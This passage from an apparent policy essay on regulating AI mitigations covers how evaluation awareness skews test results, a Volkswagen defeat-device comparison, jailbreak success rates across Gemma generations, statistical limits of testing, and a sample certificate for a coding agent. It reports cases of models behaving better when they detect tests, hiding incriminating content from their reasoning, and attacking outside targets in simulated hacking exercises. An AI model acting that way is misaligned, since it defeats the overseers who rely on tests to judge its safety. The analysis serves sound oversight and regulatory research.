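The possible error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *g* its failure rate in those runs, and *f* its failure rate in the others. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a)f + a · g.

Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that g = 0, and never mistakes real work for a test. Its failure rate in real use is then the measured rate divided by 1 − a. If the model recognised 50.6% of tests, Apollo's figure, its real failure rate would be about twice the measured rate, and a regulator could allow for that with a stricter limit. If it recognised 90%, the real rate would be ten times the measured rate. If it recognised every test, it would pass however badly it behaved in real use.

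Evaluation awareness can also distort e(m). A safety instruction might have no effect on behaviour in real use but make the model more likely to detect a test, raising *a* from 10% to 50%. Under the same assumptions, measured failures would then fall by 44%.

OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's improvement. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model showed awareness. If Astra had behaved better only because it thought it was being tested, its advantage should have shrunk in those tasks.

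However, this check detects test awareness only when the model puts it into words, so the true value of *a* may be higher than the measured one. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

A test can also overstate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, then *g* is higher than *f* and the test overstates the danger. The institute is still investigating this, so a regulator couldn't yet say which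 way to correct the result.

The problem also appears at Anthropic. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo found no flagrant misalignment but so much evaluation awareness that Apollo doubted how much its tests had shown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

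### The Volkswagen precedent

An outcome rule can fail when a product can detect that it is being tested, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. According to the notice, software in the cars detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

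In the notation above, *a* was close to 1, so good laboratory results provided almost no information about emissions on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to cars and measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

The nearest equivalent for AI is to measure failures in real use, or in replays of real tasks like OpenAI's. Evaluation awareness appeared in only 0.76% of the original tasks that OpenAI replayed, so the models rarely treated real work as a test. Such measurements work for failures that are fairly common and leave a visible trace. They are much less useful for catastrophes, which a regulator has to prevent even once.

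Volkswagen also broke a separate American rule against "defeat devices", parts that weaken a car's emissions controls in normal use, so passing the test was no defence. Legislators could similarly ban developers from making a model behave differently when it detects an evaluation. This would deter deliberate cheating, but a language model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which a ban would not prevent. It would also be harder to detect, because investigators could look for the software Volkswagen's engineers wrote, whereas the model would have no separate piece of code to find.

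### Process rules and paperwork

Both tests and techniques can fail in ways that vary between models, so there is a good case for making the developer responsible for finding mitigations that work. The developer knows its own model best and can refit or replace a mitigation. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, found that the regulatory systems they studied rely mainly on duties of this sort, which require firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures, and then improve the safeguards.

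Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that this approach assumes a firm can foresee and control what its systems do. Autonomous agents weaken both assumptions. The firm using an agent may also know little about the model inside it, because developers often keep information about its risks confidential. The firm could follow its plan carefully and still not notice that its safety instruction stopped working when the model changed.

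The more familiar objection is that a firm can produce excellent documents without making its product safer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the company was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. A risk that is low because capabilities are limited may not stay low in the next model, even if the developer repeats every step of the process.

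This was a fairly light review of one document, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. METR had much more access for two reports in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers go faster.

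These reviews show that a process can produce outside criticism. METR saw private evidence, disagreed with Anthropic on an important point and said so publicly. But readers can't check most of the evidence behind that disagreement, and METR can't make Anthropic act on it. A process rule therefore needs a regulator with access to the evidence and the authority to require changes.

Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, have regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and quickly build up the regulator's expertise. They think the rules should probably become more specific over time. Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are still immature, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better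 at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The uneven effects of instructions and steering support the assumption that safety practices are immature. They say specific rules might be better from the start if their assumptions are wrong.

One of their examples of a specific rule is a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which names a technique. But a regulator can make its rules more specific without naming techniques. It could begin by requiring developers to test their mitigations properly, and later specify the number of test requests, the judge and the highest acceptable failure rate.

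### Mixed designs

Many practical proposals combine the three kinds of rule. They differ in who chooses the technique and in what happens when it fails on a particular model.

| Design | Who sets the result? | Who chooses the technique? | If it does nothing on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named type of measure with a required result | Regulator | Regulator chooses the type, firm the version | The firm must improve it |
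| Outcome floor with a replaceable default | Regulator | Regulator, unless the firm proves an alternative | The firm must add or substitute something |
| Regulatory market | Government | Private regulator and firm | The private regulator must act |
| Process rule with outside testing | Firm | Firm | The tester reports it, and the firm's plan determines the response |

Wu and Liu describe an example of the first design, although they class it as an outcome rule. Since 2012, new passenger cars in the United States have needed electronic stability control that meets performance criteria, but manufacturers can choose how to build it. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar rule requiring image generators to have filters that prevent sexual images of real people made without their consent. They acknowledge that users have found ways around existing filters. This design works where one type of measure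 can succeed on every product, which is more plausible for filters than for instructions.

Clark and Hadfield propose regulatory markets, in which governments would set the outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. Competition should reward private regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the outcomes, including different methods for different models, but it could also reward leniency. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about private involvement in regulation. Governments would still need reliable tests to check whether a private regulator was doing its job.

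A regulator can set a minimum standard of safety and name a default measure that usually meets it. This keeps some of the simplicity of a rule that names a technique, but lets a firm use something else if it proves that the alternative is at least as good. To judge that claim, the regulator needs test results with and without the mitigation.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows why it isn't enough to test models with their safeguards in place. In its tests of four older models, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 correctly answered 70 to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, compared with about 45% for Gemini, so o1 could do more harm if their safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used these knowledge scores as a substitute for a true baseline.

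### A firm whose model ignores the default

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum standard for coding agents, under which they may run malicious code in at most 10% of test cases and reject at most 5% of clean software. The default mitigation is a reminder to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe, like the one Liu and colleagues tested on ten agents.

A hypothetical firm tests its agent on 400 malicious cases and 400 clean ones. The agent, which behaves much like Kimi K2, runs the malicious code in 352 cases (88%) without the reminder and 348 (87%) with it. The firm could add the reminder and start selling under a technique rule, but would have to do more under the mixed rule.

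The firm adds a scanner that checks each download before the agent can run it. The scanner stops about 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, so the agent now runs malicious code in 35 cases, or 8.75%. The scanner also rejects 16 clean downloads, or 4%. The firm meets both limits in this sample, although the regulator would have to decide how much to allow for chance. The firm can now drop the reminder, which had almost no effect.

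The regulator would do better to define "equal effect" by the remaining failure rate than by the size of the improvement, which penalises models for starting out safe. If the scanner only had to match the reminder's effect on this firm's model, a 1-point improvement would be enough, and almost any measure would qualify. If it had to match the reminder's average effect on other models, about 35 points, a measure that left the agent failing 53% of the time would pass. A firm whose agent failed only 20% of the time to begin with could never qualify.

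Testing would still burden a small firm that rents a model from a large developer. The regulator could reduce that burden by publishing a list of model versions on which the default reaches the floor. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the reminder brought Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to about 3%, so both might qualify if they also accepted clean software. A firm renting either model could then add the reminder and rely on the published result. A firm renting Kimi K2 would need its own solution, or one the developer had already tested. Each listing would have to end when the developer changed the model, because the reminder might not work on the new version.

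## Certifying a mitigation for a model it was never tried on

If a listing ends whenever the developer changes the model, the regulator soon faces a new version with no test results. Samwald and colleagues say in the European code that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic-risk evaluations, but Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. A regulator may therefore want to certify a mitigation for a new model using results from older ones.

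The certificate could be based on the new model's similarity to one that passed testing with the mitigation, on a statistical forecast from several tested models, or on a feature of the mitigation that limits harm from any model. A short test of the new model would add direct evidence, though less than a full test.

### The European route for similar models

Appendix 2 of the code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for less work on the risk of cyberattacks but not on the risk of biological weapons.

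A reference model must either have gone on the market before the code came out on July 10, 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found acceptable and been reported on to the AI Office. An older model can therefore qualify without that assessment. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, behaviour and mitigations, and no other good reason to think the model's risk is unacceptable.

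The new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour or mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

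The developer of a model that qualifies doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outsiders free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code requires for the most capable models.

The developer must justify the claim in its report to the AI Office, and the code does not exempt similar models from mitigation testing. The tests may be smaller, though. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a hypothetical developer might apply the code, allows "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that such a model stays within known bounds.

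This approach works when the danger depends on what a model can do. A model that knows less than the reference model about making a pathogen cannot help as much with making one, even if every safeguard fails.

Certifying a new model by its similarity to a reference model works much less well when the reference model was acceptable only because of a mitigation. The new model could score slightly lower on the benchmarks and be given the same safety instruction, but not follow it. A developer that hadn't measured the instruction's effect wouldn't know about this difference. The ten coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested looked much alike until they received the reminder about malicious code, after which their failure rates ranged from 3% to 89%. To certify a mitigation by similarity, a regulator would need evidence that both models respond to it in the same way, which Appendix 2 doesn't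 require.

A developer can rarely use another company's model as the reference, because it needs all the information required for a full assessment of that model. This includes the weights, which are unavailable for models that companies offer only over the internet. Llama and Qwen models come with their weights, but a full assessment also includes a description of the training method and data, which few developers publish in detail. METR therefore limits the route to a developer's own models and those for which the developer has "weights and training details". Published test results can't easily replace this information. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare between developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

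A reference model can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, although the general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies.

The AI Office can now check these claims. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Choosing how large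 a difference in benchmark scores counts as negligible is the same kind of decision.

### Safety across four generations of Gemma

The code compares single versions of models, so a result for one version doesn't automatically cover the rest of its family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) gives a reason not to certify a whole family at once, though a regulator might prefer to do so because it is simpler.

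Mitra used a program that repeatedly altered 400 harmful requests, for instance by adding a role-play or an encoding. For each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, the program kept the highest-scoring attack. The attack success rate is the share of these kept attacks that drew a harmful answer, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B. Mitra ran the program three times on each model and also tried the original requests. The table shows success rates in per cent.

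| Model | Unaltered requests | Evolved attacks | Evolved, cybercrime | Evolved, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 19.0 | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3 | 33.7 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 52.8 |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation, with or without the search. Its lowest result in three runs was 32.9%, above the highest for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%). Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, since even a perfect separation between two models would arise by chance 10% of the time. The judge is another weakness, since a larger Llama model agreed with only 34 of its 46 verdicts that a response was harmful.

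Mitra tested the models as Google released them, so the results concern Google's safety training and don't show how an added instruction or filter would carry over. They are still evidence against certifying a whole model family, because a certificate based on Gemma 2 would have covered a successor that was probably easier to attack. An operator who chose a cybercrime filter based on the results for the first three generations would also have gained little on Gemma 4, where misinformation was the main problem.

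The European conditions, if they had applied, would have prevented the mistake with Gemma 3. It was the first generation to accept images, a known change that should prompt a closer look. Mitra suspects that this change disrupted the earlier safety training, though the data can't confirm it. The same conditions would probably also have required a full assessment of Gemma 4, because it is larger and presumably more capable, even though it was the safest of the four.

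### Forecasting from the models already tested

A regulator with results from enough models could try to predict a mitigation's effect on the next one. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested eleven models with a safety prompt meant for agents that had learned bad habits from memory. In the sales cases, the prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 100 percentage points on GPT-5.2, 90 on Gemini 3 Pro, 70 on GLM-4.7, 60 on Grok 4 and 20 on MiniMax M2.1. The rate did not change on four models, and it rose by 20 points on both Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B.

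The mean reduction, x̄, is 27.3 points and the standard deviation, s, is 44.3. Two different 95% intervals follow from these numbers:

for the average effect: x̄ ± t · s/√n,

for the effect on one new model: x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of models and t, which allows for the small sample, is 2.23 when n = 11. The average effect lies between −2.5 and 57 points. The prediction interval for a twelfth model runs from −76 to 130, which goes beyond the largest possible reduction of 100. The prompt could cure the next model or make it far worse.

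Testing more models narrows the interval for the average. The prediction interval also reflects the differences between models, which don't shrink as more are tested. Even with thousands of models and the same spread, that interval would extend about 87 points either side of the mean. Leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never failed and so couldn't improve, hardly changes the result.

Part of the spread is chance, since each model faced only about ten sales cases. But the effect of the reminder about malicious code also varies widely between models, even with 371 cases per model. Its average effect lies between 11 and 59 points, so it clearly helps on average, but the interval for an eleventh model is −45 to 114 points.

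These intervals assume that effects follow a bell curve, but most of the effects in sales are either close to zero or above 60 points. A simpler method avoids the assumption. If the next model is like a random draw from the same pool as the n tested models, its chance of doing worse than all of them is 1/(n + 1), because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 tested models that chance is 5%, so a regulator could treat the worst result so far as a floor. The floor is useful only if the worst result is good, and in the sales cases it was a 20-point increase in failures.

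The next model isn't a random draw either. Liu and colleagues' eleven models include two from Alibaba and two from ByteDance, and each pair may behave alike. A new generation may differ from all eleven. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy for workplace agents removed between 57% and 63% of failures on three GPT-5.6 models, which gives a prediction interval of 43% to 76% for a fourth model, but it removed only 12% on GPT-6 Astra.

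Forecasting the failure rate that remains after mitigation would have worked better than forecasting the improvement. Based on the GPT-5.6 models, the interval for the remaining rate is 1.2% to 12.8%, which contains Astra's rate of 3.0%. This forecast can hold even when the improvement differs, because a new model may be safer to begin with. It is also sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Inoculation with an English instruction left hard-coding at about 5% on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, so the interval for another model is about 3% to 7%. Results from three models are weak evidence for certifying the method on a fourth, but they would justify trying it there.

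### A limit that holds for every model

Some filters can be certified without predicting the model's behavior. Suppose a scanner blocks 97 of 100 malicious programs before an agent can run them. The worst possible agent, which runs everything it receives, fails only on the other three, so no agent can fail on more than 3% of that set, whatever its family or training.

The regulator can therefore test the scanner separately from any agent and certify an upper limit on the failure rate for models that don't exist yet. The scanner also rejects the same clean programs for every agent, although a cautious agent may reject more itself.

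The guarantee holds only if everything dangerous passes through the filter. It doesn't cover an agent that downloads code by another route or writes equivalent code itself, and a more capable agent may be better at finding ways around the filter. A filter on a model's answers has no comparable guarantee, because its accuracy depends on how the model writes. Safety instructions, steering and safety training act through the model, so testing them can't provide such a guarantee either.

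### A short test of the new model

When no such limit is available, the regulator needs at least some results from the new model. Suppose the model fails on a share p of possible cases and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

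For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

The limit applied earlier to Apollo's tests of Astra is called the rule of three. A developer who wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs 300 tests without a failure. With one failure in n tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 475 tests.

Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time.

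The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester might write 30 attacks and make ten variants of each by changing names and details. If all ten variants of an attack always give the same result, 300 clean tests are worth only 30, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. For partial overlap, a common correction is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55 and the limit is 5.5%.

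Attackers undermine the rule more completely, because they don't choose requests at random. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse the wording that worked and share it. A random test would probably miss a flaw that affects one request in 100,000, but an attacker who knows about the flaw could exploit it nearly every time.

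Testing a new model with old attacks can make it look safer than it is. When Mitra replayed attacks developed on the other generations against Gemma 3, between 4.5% and 6.7% succeeded, compared with 33.7% of those developed on Gemma 3 itself. A regulator that retested Gemma 3 with its existing collection would have underestimated the success rate of attacks at least fivefold. To measure resistance to attack, testers have to search for new attacks on the new model and report how much effort they put in. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, METR's draft calls for thousands of hours of attempts that find no universal jailbreak, a single method that generally gets past the safeguards. Adding more test cases also won't help if the model recognises that it is being tested.

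For ordinary failures, however, a very small test can catch a mitigation that has stopped working. Suppose the regulator runs 30 malicious-code cases with the reminder and passes the model if it fails at most five. Two of the ten agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment had failure rates of about 3% with the reminder and would almost certainly pass. Seven had rates of 60% or more, and each would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The result would be in doubt only for GPT-5.2, which had a 21% failure rate and would have a 38% chance of passing. Because failure rates differ so much between models, forecasts are useless but failures are easy to detect. A regulator would therefore learn more from 30 cases on the new model than from 371 cases on each of ten others.

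### How other regulators extrapolate

Regulators of medicines, engines and medical devices also approve products that nobody has fully tested, relying on knowledge of which differences matter.

A drug company with trial results from one region may want approval in another. Since 1998, Guideline E5 of the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups, has set out how to judge whether genetics, diet or medical practice is likely to change the drug's effects. The risk is higher if a small change in dose makes a large difference, or if patients break the drug down mainly through one enzyme that varies between populations. If the regulator is unsure, it can ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new region. If patients there respond to the drug in a similar way, the regulator can rely on the larger foreign trials for the rest of the evidence.

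This is reasonable for drugs because people everywhere have largely the same organs and enzymes, and pharmacologists can measure many of the relevant differences. Language models have nothing comparable in common, and nobody knows which features of a model determine its response to a safety instruction. The bridging study is still a good design to copy. A short test would check whether the new model responds as the earlier ones did, and the regulator would rely on the larger body of results only if it does. A developer could make the comparison more informative by testing several strengths of a steering vector, much as a bridging study may compare several doses.

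The US Environmental Protection Agency lets manufacturers certify engines in families. Under its rules for off-road diesel engines, engines in a family share features that affect emissions, such as fuel, combustion cycle, cylinder size and exhaust treatment. The manufacturer tests the version most likely to exceed the limits, and the result covers the rest of the family. A certificate lasts for one model year, although the manufacturer can ask to reuse old data if nothing relevant has changed.

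An AI developer's "family" is mostly a brand name. To copy the engine rules, a regulator would need a list of features that predict how a mitigation works. Da Silva and colleagues looked for such features in 36 models and found none that predicted how steering works. The regulator would also need to know which version to test as the worst case, and the evidence on size is mixed. The smaller models did worse with the faithfulness instruction, but O'Brien and colleagues' training method worked on the middle-sized Nemotron model and not reliably on the smaller or larger one. For now, the engine rules are a better precedent for expiry dates than for grouping models.

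The closest precedent is the regulation of medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

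Under the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for permission but still has to test each change. This makes the approach easier to defend for AI models than extrapolating from other products, because nobody has to assume that the new version behaves like the old one. But it depends on the device having a defined use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan. A plan could define the use of a coding agent, but not of a general-purpose model. The manufacturer also has to know when the software changes, so a firm that rents its model would need the developer to announce every update or keep the old version available.

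### A worked certificate

The hypothetical firm with the scanner now wants to move its coding agent to a model from a different family. The limits are still 10% for running malicious code and 5% for rejecting clean programs. The regulator agreed to a plan for such changes when it approved the first version.

The plan has to allow for chance. The firm's first agent met both limits in its sample, but its true rates could have been as high as about 11% and 6%. To be 95% confident that each rate is within its limit, the regulator now tests an agent on 400 malicious programs and 400 clean ones, and passes it only if it runs at most 29 of the malicious programs and rejects at most 12 of the clean ones.

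The scanner lets 44 of the 400 new malicious programs through. Its guarantee for any agent is therefore a failure rate of 11% on that set, which isn't enough, so the firm has to test the agent too. Without the scanner, the new agent runs 300 of the malicious programs. With it, the agent runs 24 and rejects 10 clean programs. It passes, and the regulator issues this certificate:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
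| Scope | One version of the model, one version of the scanner, and the exact tools and system prompt in the test. Only for coding tasks that use public software, with instructions in English. |
| Claim | At 95% confidence for each limit, the agent runs malicious code in under 10% of cases like those in the test and rejects under 5% of clean programs. |
| Evidence | 400 malicious programs, each with a different attack, and 400 clean ones, all new to the firm. Results with and without the scanner. System logs, and not a judge model, show whether code ran. |
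| Attack search | An outside team spends 100 hours looking for ways past the scanner. The firm fixes what the team finds before the final test, and the certificate states the hours spent. |
| Exclusions | No claim about attackers who study this product, or about any other kind of harm. |
| Retesting | After any change to the weights, scanner, tools or system prompt, a new kind of use, or a serious incident with this model or a similar one. |
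| Expiry | Six months after issue. |

The scope includes the task because a prompt can work on one task and fail on another, as Liu and colleagues' memory prompt did with GPT-5.2. The results without the scanner matter because the agent would run three-quarters of the malicious programs if the scanner failed or an attacker got around it.

Several of the triggers come from the European code, which requires an updated report if further training, new tools or an incident undermines the case for a model's safety. METR's draft adds checkpoints during development, including each doubling of effective computing power and the end of every post-training phase. The firm can't observe those stages when it rents a model, so its contract with the developer has to require notice of any change to the weights. The six-month expiry matches the code's interval for updating reports on the most capable models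 and limits the damage if the firm misses a change.

Under the plan, a firm that changes the weights can keep its product on the market if it first tests the agent on 30 new malicious programs and 30 clean ones, and the agent gets no more than five of either wrong. An agent that still runs 6% of malicious programs would pass the malicious-code part about 99% of the time, while one that runs half of them would pass about once in 6,000 tries. An agent that runs 20% has a 43% chance of passing that part, so the permission to continue is provisional. The firm has 20 business days to repeat the full test, and if the agent hasn't passed by then, the firm must go back to the certified version or suspend the agent.
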